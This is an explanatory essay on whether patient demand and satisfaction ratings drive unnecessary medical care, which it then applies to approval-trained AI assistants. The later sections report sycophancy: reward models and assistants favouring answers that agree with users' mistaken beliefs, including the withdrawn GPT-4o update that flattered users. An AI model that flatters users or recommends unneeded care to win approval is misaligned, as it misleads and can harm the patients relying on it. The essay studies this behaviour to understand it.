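Chinese doctors had strong financial incentives to prescribe. For *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse* (2011), Currie, Lin and Zhang sent two actors with the same flu-like complaint to each doctor. One actor only described the symptoms, while the other also asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to the actor who asked the question and said more about side effects, although the quality of the interaction suffered. Because the actors who asked for nothing got more antibiotics,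 the researchers concluded that overuse in China was "largely a supply-side phenomenon", meaning that doctors and hospitals drove it.

But the doctors may have assumed that quiet patients wanted antibiotics, and the well-informed question may have corrected that assumption. The experiment is therefore evidence against active demand as the cause, but doctors may still have been responding to demand they imagined.

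Currie, Lin and Meng (2012), in *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand*, tested whether doctors prescribe antibiotics because patients ask for them or because the hospital profits from the sale. In some visits, an actor posing as a patient asked for an antibiotic. In some of these, the actor also said they would buy it somewhere other than the hospital's pharmacy, so the hospital would earn nothing. The request raised prescribing only when the hospital stood to sell the drug, which suggests that doctors were not simply giving way to pressure. The published version, *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China* (2014), names financial incentives as the main driver, "at least in the young and healthy population" that the actors represented.

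In *Does Patient Demand Contribute to the Overuse of Prescription Drugs?*, Lopez, Sautmann and Schaner (2022) studied malaria treatment in Mali and reached a different answer. The national guideline is unusually clear that patients should get an antimalarial drug only after a positive test, but doctors often ignored it. The 2019 version of the paper reports that 58% of patients without malaria were prescribed an antimalarial on ordinary days.

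The researchers brought vouchers for a free course of antimalarial tablets to 60 public clinics, where they followed 2,055 patients. On two days at each clinic, they gave the vouchers to patients as they arrived. On two other days, they gave them to the doctors, who could choose whether to mention the offer. On another two days, there were no vouchers. Every voucher needed the doctor's signature, and the researchers paid the clinic the normal price for the tablets.

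The price of the tablets and the clinic's income from them were therefore the same whoever held the voucher. A doctor who felt no pressure would treat the same patients either way, offering the voucher to those who needed it or refusing to sign it for those who did not. The only difference was that when the patient didn't know about the voucher, the doctor could avoid an argument by not mentioning it. If more patients got tablets when they held the vouchers themselves, some doctors must have been giving in to pressure from patients. Lopez and colleagues call the time and trouble of refusing a patient "gatekeeping costs".

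Patients used 35% more vouchers when they held the vouchers themselves than when doctors held them, and 10% more patients bought malaria treatment of any kind. The increase came entirely from patients whose symptoms made malaria less likely, among whom purchases rose by 9 percentage points. Some doctors also broke the rules for patients who held a voucher. The voucher was not valid for patients who got the injections used for severe malaria, but about 4% of all patients used a voucher and got the injections on days when patients held the vouchers, compared with 1% when doctors held them.

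The researchers also looked for the financial motive that Currie and colleagues had found. A doctor who wanted to raise money for the clinic could have hidden the voucher from patients who were willing to pay for the more expensive injections. Injections would then have been more common on the days when doctors held the vouchers, but they were not.

Still, this kind of pressure explains only a small part of the overuse in Mali. Prescriptions were about 4 points higher when patients held the vouchers, but even without vouchers, more than half of the patients who didn't have malaria got a prescription. Lopez and colleagues accept that doctors and patients may often agree on a drug the patient doesn't need, and that gaps in doctors' knowledge may add to the problem. The researchers also estimate that the vouchers raised the share of patients who had malaria and bought treatment by about 2 points,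 whoever held them.

### What doctors believe patients want

In all these experiments the doctor had a clear sign of what the patient wanted. In ordinary practice doctors often have to guess, and they often guess wrong. For *The relationship between perceived parental expectations and pediatrician antimicrobial prescribing behavior* (1999), Mangione-Smith and colleagues interviewed 306 parents of children with coughs, sore throats or earaches before the visit about what they expected. Afterwards they asked the ten pediatricians what they thought the parents had wanted.

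Pediatricians treating illnesses that were probably viral, which antibiotics don't treat, prescribed antibiotics 62% of the time when they thought the parent wanted them and 7% of the time when they didn't think so. What parents said they wanted made no significant difference to prescribing. Parents who hoped for antibiotics and left without them were no less satisfied.

A doctor's belief about what a parent wants can matter more than what the parent actually wants, because the doctor can respond only to what they notice. Stivers and colleagues, in *Why do physicians think parents expect antibiotics?* (2003), studied recordings of the same visits. Parents rarely asked for antibiotics directly. But when a parent suggested a diagnosis, such as an ear infection, while describing the problem, the chance that the pediatrician would think they expected antibiotics rose from 29% to 47%. Questioning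 the pediatrician's view that the illness was viral had a similar effect. The researchers point out that these parents may only have wanted to hear that the child was not seriously ill, or that they had been right to come.

Doctors can feel pressure to order a test that the patient hasn't requested. A woman with migraine who says "I keep thinking it could be a tumor" hasn't asked for a CT scan, but her doctor may hear a request and order one that she would have been happy to go without. The doctor might avoid this error by asking what she was hoping for, but not by getting better at resisting patients' demands, since she made none.

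The pediatricians' answers may also have been excuses. They reported their beliefs after the visit, when they had already decided whether to prescribe, and someone who has just given a child an unnecessary antibiotic might prefer to think that the parent wanted it. The diagnoses raise the same doubt. Pediatricians diagnosed a bacterial infection in 70% of cases when they thought the parent wanted antibiotics, and in 31% when they did not. Some may have adjusted the diagnosis to fit the prescription, while others may have found real signs of infection and assumed that the parent had seen them too. The study included only ten pediatricians in two practices and can't separate these explanations. The experiment that CIDRAP describes supports part of the original interpretation, because the researchers set the patient's expectations before the doctor decided anything.

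### How often patients ask for something inappropriate

Even if patients' requests strongly influence doctors, this matters little if few patients make unreasonable ones. Keerthi Gogineni and colleagues counted unreasonable requests in cancer care, where fear and expensive treatments might make them common. Their survey covered 3,624 patients and 60 clinicians at three Philadelphia-area hospitals, according to AJMC's *Cancer Patients Do Not Demand Inappropriate Intervention, Study Finds* (2015). The clinicians reported any requests right after seeing the patient or at the end of a half-day clinic.

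Patients asked for a particular test or treatment in 8.7% of encounters, according to KFF Health News, and the clinicians considered 11.4% of those requests inappropriate. That is roughly one inappropriate request per 100 encounters. Solomon, who edits a newsletter on diagnostic testing, reports that clinicians granted seven of the 50 inappropriate requests. They granted 98.1% of the requests they considered appropriate. More than a third of the inappropriate requests were for scans.

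Anthony Back, a cancer doctor in Seattle, wrote an editorial on these results. The ASCO Post's *Clinically inappropriate patient demands of oncologists happen more infrequently than expected* quotes him on demanding patients: "In reality, it is hardly happening." He thought doctors should stop blaming patients and look at how they communicate with them.

The results are good evidence that open demands cause little of the unnecessary care in these clinics, but weaker evidence about pressure in general. The clinicians judged which requests were inappropriate, and a clinician who has just ordered a scan at a patient's request is likely to consider it justified. The survey also counted only what patients asked for. It would have missed nearly all the pressure that Mangione-Smith's pediatricians believed they were under, because those parents rarely asked for anything. Cancer patients also have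 a serious disease that justifies many tests. Requests for antibiotics for a cold, or for a scan for back pain, may well be more common and easier to grant.

### Demand compared with habit, payment and fear of lawsuits

Doctors often name patients' wishes as a reason for low-value care, and Roczniewska and colleagues note that researchers identify patient-related factors more often than any others. But a reason doctors often mention may not be the most important one, and blaming a demanding patient is more comfortable than blaming one's own habits.

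The experiments suggest that doctors' own habits and beliefs account for a good deal of prescribing. When patients did not ask for a specific drug, 10% of doctors still prescribed an antidepressant for adjustment disorder, and 24% would have prescribed Celebrex for a sore knee.

How much payment matters seems to depend on how a health system pays for care. It was decisive in the Chinese hospitals. But primary care doctors in Sweden, who usually draw a salary that doesn't depend on the clinic's fees, still reported being much more willing to provide a useless service when a patient wanted it. So doctors don't need to profit from a request to grant it. Some doctors elsewhere have a further reason to agree, because their pay depends partly on patients' ratings.

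Fear of lawsuits is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied the risk of being sued. The Swedish survey comes closest, since it measured how much doctors worried about missing a serious illness. Doctors who worried more were more likely to provide the practice, by about 4 points for each standard deviation of worry, but they were not significantly more responsive to requests. They may have been worried about the patient rather than about being sued. American doctors often mention lawsuits when they explain why they order scans, so they might answer differently.

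*Effects of direct to consumer advertising* (2021) reviewed research on whether advertising leads patients to request drugs and doctors to prescribe them. Only four of the 989 articles met its standards, and only one of those was a randomized trial. The reviewers concluded with moderate confidence that doctors grant most of these requests, and that the requests lead to both better care for depression and overprescribing. They did not have high confidence in any of their conclusions because nobody had repeated the trial.

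The amount of unnecessary care that requests cause depends on how much a request sways doctors and how many patients make one. In the experiment by Kravitz and colleagues, doctors prescribed an antidepressant to 10% of the actors who portrayed adjustment disorder and asked for nothing, and to 55% of those who asked for Paxil. If real patients were treated at roughly these rates and 1 in 100 asked for Paxil, requests would cause about 4% of antidepressant prescriptions for the condition. That share would rise to about 31% if 10 in 100 asked, and about 69% if half did. An AI assistant that led more patients to ask could therefore add a lot of unnecessary care, even if doctors became no more willing to agree.

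## Whether pleasing patients goes with more care

Many health systems ask patients to rate their care, and some tie money to the ratings, so a doctor who refuses a request may be penalized. These ratings are the closest human counterpart to training an AI on user approval, because the doctor's reward depends on the patient's judgment. If patients give higher ratings to doctors who order more care, a system that rewards ratings also rewards unnecessary care, even if nobody intends it to.

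Patient ratings can matter considerably to hospitals, health plans and doctors. One Medicare program pays hospitals partly by performance, and a patient survey made up 30% of each hospital's score in fiscal 2014, according to slides by Hays (2016), a health services researcher at UCLA. Medicare also counts patients' answers in the star ratings of private Medicare plans, according to *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*. Patients who use telemedicine, seeing a doctor by video or phone, can often choose the doctor, and KETR (2018) reports that ratings affect the choice.

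*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) cites a study in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain. This is consistent with satisfaction scores pushing doctors to order more, but doctors with such contracts may also differ from others in other ways.

### Ratings after a refusal

Anthony Jerant, a family doctor at the University of California, Davis, led a study of what happens when doctors refuse patients' requests. The researchers surveyed 1,141 adults about 1,319 visits to 56 family doctors at one clinic. Doctors granted 85% of requests, and patients gave significantly lower satisfaction scores after a refusal, according to *When physicians say 'no' to requests, patient satisfaction suffers* in Becker's Hospital Review. Jerant thought patients probably react badly because refusals are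 so unusual.

Magnan, Franks and colleagues (2020) analyzed the same visits further in *When Physicians Say No*. Patients reported that physicians refused 228 requests, including 48 for scans, 48 for pain medication, 42 for laboratory tests, 40 for other new drugs and 26 for referrals. Only 10 were for antibiotics, so the study provides little evidence about them.

The study also can't show how patients respond to a justified refusal, because nobody judged whether the requests were reasonable. A patient who needed a referral and didn't get one has good reason to give a low score. The same patients reported both the refusals and their satisfaction, and a request counted as refused if the doctor ignored it or only partly met it. Patients who were already annoyed with their doctor may have been quicker to say that a request was ignored or only partly met.

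### Five stars for an antibiotic

Antibiotics for colds and coughs are a clearer test, because most of these illnesses are viral. Martinez and colleagues (2018) studied 8,437 patients who consulted a US telemedicine service about a respiratory infection. Two-thirds got an antibiotic, and getting one was the factor most strongly linked to satisfaction, KETR reports.

The pattern also held between doctors, whose prescribing rates ranged from 19% to 90%. In NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018), the infectious disease specialist Paul Sax points out that doctors reached the top quarter for satisfaction only if they prescribed antibiotics at least half the time. Almost all those in the top tenth prescribed them at more than 75% of visits. The correlation between prescribing and ratings was 0.41, so prescribing accounts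 for about 17% of the variation in doctors' ratings.

In a study of children by Foster and colleagues, parents gave five stars after 93.4% of telemedicine visits that ended with an antibiotic, compared with 80.8% of the others. But Healio's *Pediatricians less likely than non-pediatricians to prescribe antibiotics via telemedicine* (2019) reports that pediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors and still got better ratings. Drugs other than antibiotics raised ratings too, so parents may partly have been rewarding the doctor for giving them something.

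Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, studied a service that trains its doctors and nurse practitioners to avoid unnecessary antibiotics and to explain why. They included only adults with colds or bronchitis who had no other condition that might justify an antibiotic. The average ratings below are calculated from their counts of each star rating.

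| What the patient received | Rated visits | Five stars | One star | Average rating | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic | 7,074 | 97.7% | 0.1% | 4.97 | 9.3 minutes |
| Another drug only | 29,654 | 95.6% | 0.4% | 4.93 | 9.4 minutes |
| No prescription | 10,967 | 92.4% | 2.4% | 4.83 | 8.4 minutes |

Kambam and colleagues doubt that such small gaps are meaningful. For most patients they probably aren't, but a doctor who competes for patients on a public rating may care about a tenth of a star. One-star ratings were also about 17 times as common after no prescription as after an antibiotic. But a clinician who replaced every antibiotic with a nasal spray or cough medicine would apparently lose only about 0.03 stars. The clinicians in this service did something similar, prescribing antibiotics at 15% of visits and only other drugs at 62%. Half of the study's authors worked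 for the company, and 30% of patients left no rating.

None of these studies assigned antibiotics at random, so the antibiotic may not be what pleased the patients. In *Point-prevalence survey of outpatient antibiotic prescription at a tertiary medical center*, a study of outpatients at a Sri Lankan hospital, patients who got antibiotics were more often satisfied than those who got other drugs. Yet only 22% of the antibiotic recipients knew they had been given one, so most of them can't have been pleased about getting an antibiotic in particular. They may have been more satisfied because they had different illnesses or doctors who took more trouble.

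### English and Scottish practices

In *Antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction in primary care*, Ashworth, White and colleagues compared antibiotic prescribing at 7,800 English general practices with almost a million responses to a national patient survey. Practices that prescribed more antibiotics had more satisfied patients, and antibiotic prescribing predicted overall satisfaction better than any of the other 12 prescribing measures they examined.

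But the effect was small. By their estimate, a practice that prescribed half as many antibiotics would score 1% to 2% lower. Small differences can still matter in the national ranking, because many practices have nearly the same score. A 25% cut in antibiotic prescribing would lower a practice's score by 0.5% to 1% and its ranking by 3 to 6 percentile points, according to MDDUS's *Patient satisfaction ratings linked to antibiotic prescribing* (2015).

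Studies that follow practices over time can show what happens when a practice changes its habits, which a comparison at one point in time can't. Guthrie, Malcolm and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between declining antibiotic use in primary care in Scotland*, followed Scottish practices from 2012 to 2018. Antibiotic prescribing fell by 15% overall and by 30% in the quarter of practices with the largest cuts. Patient satisfaction fell across Scotland, but not significantly more in practices that had cut more. Hospital admissions for infection rose least in the practices with the largest cuts, so there was no sign that they were withholding antibiotics from people who needed them.

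The Scottish result rules out a large loss of satisfaction but not a small one. At the worst end of its margin of error, the practices that cut antibiotic prescribing most would have lost about 0.65 percentage points. The English estimate implies a loss of 0.6% to 1.2% for a cut of that size. This comparison is rough because the two surveys score satisfaction differently, but the studies conflict less than their main results suggest. A practice can probably prescribe far fewer antibiotics with very little loss of patient satisfaction.

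### Satisfied patients, spending and deaths

Fenton and colleagues asked whether satisfied patients use more care of every kind. They used a national survey that follows Americans for two years, and compared the satisfaction of 51,946 adults in the first year with their use of care in the second. They also had death records for 36,428 of these adults, covering an average of 3.9 years.

"The Cost of Satisfaction" (Fenton et al., 2012) compared the most and least satisfied quarters of patients, adjusting for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care. The most satisfied quarter had 8.8% higher total health care spending and 9.1% higher spending on prescription drugs. They were also more likely to be admitted to the hospital, though slightly less likely to visit an emergency department, and their risk of death was 26% higher.

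Fenton and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors please patients by ordering care that then harms them, but they urge caution about this interpretation. In their survey, patients rated how often doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time, and gave their care an overall score. The survey did not cover whether patients had requested anything or needed the care they got.

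Sicker people might also depend on and value their doctors more. The researchers tested this by leaving out patients who rated their health as poor and had three or more chronic diseases. The gap in the risk of death grew to 44%, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But their list of eight chronic diseases omitted cancer, so some very ill people could have remained in the comparison.

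Another possible problem is that some people rate everything highly. If two patients call their health "good", the more generous rater is probably sicker and is also likely to rate the doctor more highly. Adjusting for self-rated health could then make satisfied patients look healthier than they are, and their spending look excessive. This is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that, before any adjustment, the most satisfied patients spent just 2% more than the least satisfied ($4,729 versus $4,646).

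Unnecessary care can't easily explain an effect on deaths this large. About 3.8% of the patients died, so a 26% higher risk means roughly one extra death per 100 people over the four years. The most satisfied quarter also had about one extra person per 100 admitted to the hospital in a year. Even if that gap lasted all four years, about one in four of these extra patients would have had to die because they were admitted to account for the extra deaths. Drugs and outpatient procedures could account for some deaths, but probably not enough. The risk also didn't rise steadily with satisfaction, since the two middle quarters had death rates close to that of the least satisfied quarter.

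Later research supports Fenton and colleagues' finding on spending more than their finding on deaths. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* used 2010–2011 data from the same national survey and again found that people who spent more were more satisfied. But it used spending to predict satisfaction, whereas Fenton and colleagues used satisfaction to predict spending, so the two studies don't establish which comes first. People may like their doctors more after getting a lot of care.

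Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) reviewed the wider literature in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* and concluded nearly the opposite of Fenton and colleagues, that better patient experiences go with better outcomes and less use of care. The reviewers had a stake in the answer, since Hays, who co-wrote the review, lists the paper among replies from the team behind the surveys. *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties* reports more deaths in counties with lower-rated clinics and hospitals, which also contrasts with Fenton and colleagues' findings. That comparison is even weaker evidence about cause, because counties differ in many ways besides their clinics.

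The type of rating may explain some of the disagreement. Survey questions about whether the doctor explained things clearly reward good communication, which could reduce unnecessary care, while a one-to-five-star rating rewards whatever the patient liked, including being prescribed an antibiotic.

### Explanation instead of a prescription

Some doctors and researchers reply that patients mainly want explanation and reassurance, and that a doctor who provides these can refuse a prescription without losing approval. The review *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care* found that patients who received information and reassurance tended to be highly satisfied, but that those who expected antibiotics and didn't get them were less satisfied. In the Sri Lankan study, 58% of satisfied patients cited the medicine as a reason, and only 12% cited the doctor having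 listened.

Better evidence comes from trials of delayed prescriptions, such as one the patient should use only if the illness doesn't improve within a few days. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* compares satisfaction after delayed and immediate prescriptions in three trials.

| Trial | Satisfied, delayed prescription | Satisfied, immediate prescription |
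|---|---|---|
| Arroll and colleagues | 96% | 94% |
| Little and colleagues, first trial | 93% | 96% |
| Little and colleagues, second trial | 77% | 91% |

Only the gap in the last trial in the table was statistically significant. Another trial by Little and colleagues compared several kinds of delayed prescription with no antibiotic at all and found no significant difference in satisfaction. So a contingency plan usually, but not always, preserves satisfaction. It may also change what patients expect next time. In the last trial in the table, 46% of patients with a delayed prescription believed that antibiotics were effective for their illness, compared with 76% of those who got one immediately.

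These trials may understate how much a doctor's star ratings fall when the doctor doesn't prescribe immediately. Sax cites an earlier trial in which patients given an immediate prescription were more likely to be "very satisfied", even though they recovered no better. A patient who is only satisfied may give four stars, which counts against the doctor on a service where 95% of ratings are five stars.

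Explaining a refusal also takes time. Among the children in Foster's study who got no antibiotic, each extra six seconds of the visit was associated with 3% higher odds of a five-star rating, or about a third higher odds for an extra minute. Kambam and colleagues also found higher ratings after longer visits, but the difference was no greater for patients who left without a prescription. Neither result shows what the doctors said in the extra time. Visits without a prescription were the shortest in Kambam's data, so many of these patients may not have received a long explanation. Sax argues that when doctors are under pressure to see more patients and please them, the fastest solution is to do something, such as prescribe a drug or order an MRI.

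Trust may matter as much as the explanation. In the California clinic, patients whose requests were refused ranked about 12 percentile points higher in satisfaction if they were seeing their usual doctor. Magnan and colleagues suggest that such patients may accept a refusal more easily because they can ask again if their symptoms persist. Patients who keep seeing the same doctor may also have liked that doctor more to begin with.

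### Ratings of doctors and ratings of chatbots

The timing of the rating carries over most directly to AI. Kambam's patients rated the clinician in the app immediately after the visit, before they could know whether the illness would clear up by itself or the drug would have side effects. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer at the end of a conversation is in the same position. The woman with migraine would rate the advice to get a scan before she had the scan, and long before any cascade that followed. A rating given that early also can't reflect harm to other people, such as the antibiotic resistance that unnecessary prescriptions encourage.

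Doctors are also subject to influences that have no close equivalent in a chatbot trained on approval. Colleagues may read the record and ask why a patient got a scan, a court may examine the decision, and the doctor may have qualms about ordering it. These influences, along with medical training, help to explain why Kambam's clinicians gave antibiotics to so few patients even though antibiotics earned the best ratings. When a chatbot is trained on approval, ratings can directly shape its answers through the reward model. Developers have to add any competing standard themselves, for example by having doctors judge the answers.

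An assistant also has an advantage over a doctor, because it can spend ten minutes explaining why a scan is unlikely to help while no other patient has to wait. But it can't examine the woman, and it may not have the long relationship with her that seems to make a refusal easier to accept.

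## Why approval training might reproduce patient pressure

Approval training uses a mathematical rule to adjust an assistant's answers according to raters' choices. The rule can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the assistant. If raters prefer a well-explained refusal, it can also make the assistant more likely to refuse.

### From raters' choices to a reward

Before approval training, developers usually train a language model on examples of good answers. The resulting model can hold a conversation and write the pairs of answers that raters compare.

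The reward model gives each answer a score, or reward. The Bradley-Terry formula is a popular way to connect these rewards with the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and exp(r) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power r. The probability of choosing A depends only on the gap between the rewards. If they are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. If A's reward is higher by 1, the rater chooses A 73% of the time.

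Developers use the formula in reverse, adjusting the rewards until they fit the raters' choices. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees to a CT scan for the migraine patient over one that advises against it, the agreeing answer's reward must be higher by about 0.4, the natural logarithm of 60/40. The choices don't show the raters' reasons, so the agreeing answer gets the higher reward whether raters liked its medical reasoning or just its friendly tone.

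### From the reward to the assistant's behavior

Next, developers train the assistant to earn high rewards without moving too far from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard goal, which is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the assistant's answers have changed. Developers penalize this distance because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those that raters compared. Without the penalty, training could produce odd answers that happen to score well.

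The best possible solution has a simple form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

- x is the user's question and y is a possible answer.
- π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to question x.
- π(y | x) is the probability of the same answer after training.
- r(x, y) is the reward for the answer.
- β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the assistant close to the starting model, and a small β lets the reward dominate.
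- Z(x) is a scaling number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

So training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the assistant has only two possible answers to a woman who asks for a scan, agreeing or refusing, and that agreeing earns a bonus of δ over refusing. Dividing the formula for agreeing by the formula for refusing removes Z(x) and leaves:

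odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × exp(δ/β)

If the starting model agrees 10% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 1 to 9, or 0.11. When δ/β is 1, training multiplies these odds by 2.7 to give 0.30, which is a rate of about 23%. When δ/β is 2, training multiplies the starting odds by 7.4, and the rate becomes about 45%.

| Rate of agreeing before training | After, δ/β = −1 | After, δ/β = 1 | After, δ/β = 2 | After, δ/β = 4 |
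|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 3% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 4% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 27% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The size of β matters as much as the raters' bias. When 60% of raters favor agreement, δ is about 0.4. If β is also 0.4, an assistant that began by agreeing 10% of the time ends at about 23%. If β is 0.1, it ends at about 86%, well above the 60% of raters who favored agreement. An outsider can't calculate the effect for a commercial assistant without knowing the β that the company used.

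Real training only approximates this solution, and real answers differ in many ways besides agreeing or refusing. But the problem doesn't depend on a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced a method that trains the assistant directly on the raters' choices, and it would pass on the same bias because it is designed to reach the same solution.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version of this result and tests it on general-knowledge questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Selecting more strongly for reward, by picking the highest-scoring answer from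 larger and larger sets, made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the rest.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. They have not tested this. If they are right, a thumbs-up from a patient who wants a scan is a less reliable guide to the answer's quality than a stranger's rating of the same conversation.

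### Do raters reward agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find out what raters prefer, using models that are now long out of date. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. They then had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer the rater had chosen. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

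More recent work suggests that the bias varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three datasets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's dataset, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of about 11 percentage points. The gap was about 9 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers, and less than 2 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters from five countries.

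Excluding ties, raters in Anthropic's collection and in Chatbot Arena picked the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the example above. Often they were right to, because the user's claim was correct, so the concern is the cases where the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about moral and personal matters, the gap in favor of the agreeable answer was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 points in Anthropic's collection and −2 points in Community Alignment. A developer's choice of raters and instructions may therefore determine whether δ is positive.

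On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

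Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. User approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. The effect of approval training is hard to isolate because the update combined several changes, including one to the assistant's memory of past conversations. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment.

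*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. It then tested users' preferences in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical assistant. Across the experiments, people rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the assistant that gave them, even though those answers had made them less willing to repair their relationship with the other person.

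A company that trains or selects models by these measures would therefore favor sycophancy. But the advice was about personal disputes, and the critical assistant told people that they had behaved badly. A refusal to recommend a scan needn't hurt anyone's pride, and the woman with migraine might be glad to hear that she probably doesn't have a tumor. The reward for agreeing could therefore be smaller in medicine than in personal disputes.

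### How lay people rate medical answers

Two studies suggest that people without medical training often can't tell good medical advice from bad. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate several assistants' answers to questions a patient might ask. The physicians rated some assistants clearly higher than others, while the lay people rated them all favorably.

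The most relevant evidence on unnecessary care comes from India, where doctors often prescribe antibiotics and injections that guidelines advise against. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026), 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore each read three pairs of chatbot conversations, about a cold, a small child's diarrhea and a tension headache. In each pair, both chatbots reached the same diagnosis, but one followed the guideline while the other recommended an antibiotic, an antidiarrheal drug or an injection.

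Fifty-four percent of participants chose the overprescribing chatbot's advice in at least two of the three cases, which is too close to half to show a real preference. But the share was 72% among participants without a university degree, compared with 36% among those with one. Some participants also found the overprescribing chatbot more empathetic or smarter, though the conversations were nearly identical apart from the treatment. If a developer had asked these participants to rate empathy separately from medical quality, their ratings would still have rewarded the unnecessary drug.

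The researchers then showed another 100 people the same overprescribing chatbot beside one that gave the guideline's advice with a short explanation. For the cold, it said that antibiotics treat bacterial infections, not colds. This time 85% preferred the guideline's advice. As a rough illustration, if each percentage is treated as the probability of a single choice, the Bradley-Terry formula gives overprescribing a reward about 0.2 higher than the unexplained advice and about 1.7 lower than the explained advice. Training on the second set of choices would make overprescribing rarer.

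Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's reward model on 266 common misconceptions and found a similar pattern. The model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

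Approval training could teach an assistant either to agree or to explain, depending partly on whether the answers that raters compare include a good explanation. However, Raghunath's participants judged invented patients and did not have the headache themselves. No actual users rated the advice they had received.

### Forces in the other direction

Developers can have medical experts decide what earns a reward. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, with marking criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, so a physician could write one that penalizes recommending a scan for typical migraine, even if the patient would like that answer. OpenAI published HealthBench as a test, but developers can use this kind of marking as a training reward by having another AI model apply the criteria. Training would then penalize agreeing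 with the patient in such cases instead of rewarding it, at least in the situations the physicians anticipated.

Marking criteria can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, because they might lead an AI judge to favor sycophantic answers. They trained a small model on marking schemes that either emphasized or played down these values. Emphasizing them raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so the danger comes from the particular criteria rather than from using an AI judge.

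OpenAI also has written rules for its models, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. They did not prevent the faulty GPT-4o update, partly because the company had no test for sycophancy before release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training and its standing instructions to the model to steer it away from flattery. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavior problems as a reason to block a release. A written rule is likely to have more effect when developers also reward the model for following it and measure whether it does.

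The medical writing that language models learn from should also limit this effect. It includes guidelines and Choosing Wisely lists that advise against many unnecessary tests, so the starting model should agree to such tests less often. In the table above, a starting rate of 1% rises only to 7% when δ/β is 2, while a rate of 10% rises to 45%. Shapira and colleagues make the same point more generally, that training has little to amplify when the starting model almost always answers correctly. Approval training should therefore do the most damage where the medical literature is divided, or where the starting model has learned it poorly.

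Extra medical training seems to make models less likely to change a diagnosis under pressure from patients. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients pressed nine models to accept a particular diagnosis. When the patient insisted on a wrong but plausible diagnosis, MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma model, changed its leading diagnosis in 48% of conversations, compared with 79% for ordinary Gemma.

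### Caution and completeness as a rival explanation

An assistant may recommend unnecessary care for reasons unrelated to what the user wants. A missed brain tumor would bring an AI company much worse publicity than a needless scan, so developers have reason to train assistants to err on the side of more checks. Some extra caution is also reasonable when an assistant can't be sure that a patient has mentioned every warning sign, even if it leads to more scans than a doctor would order.

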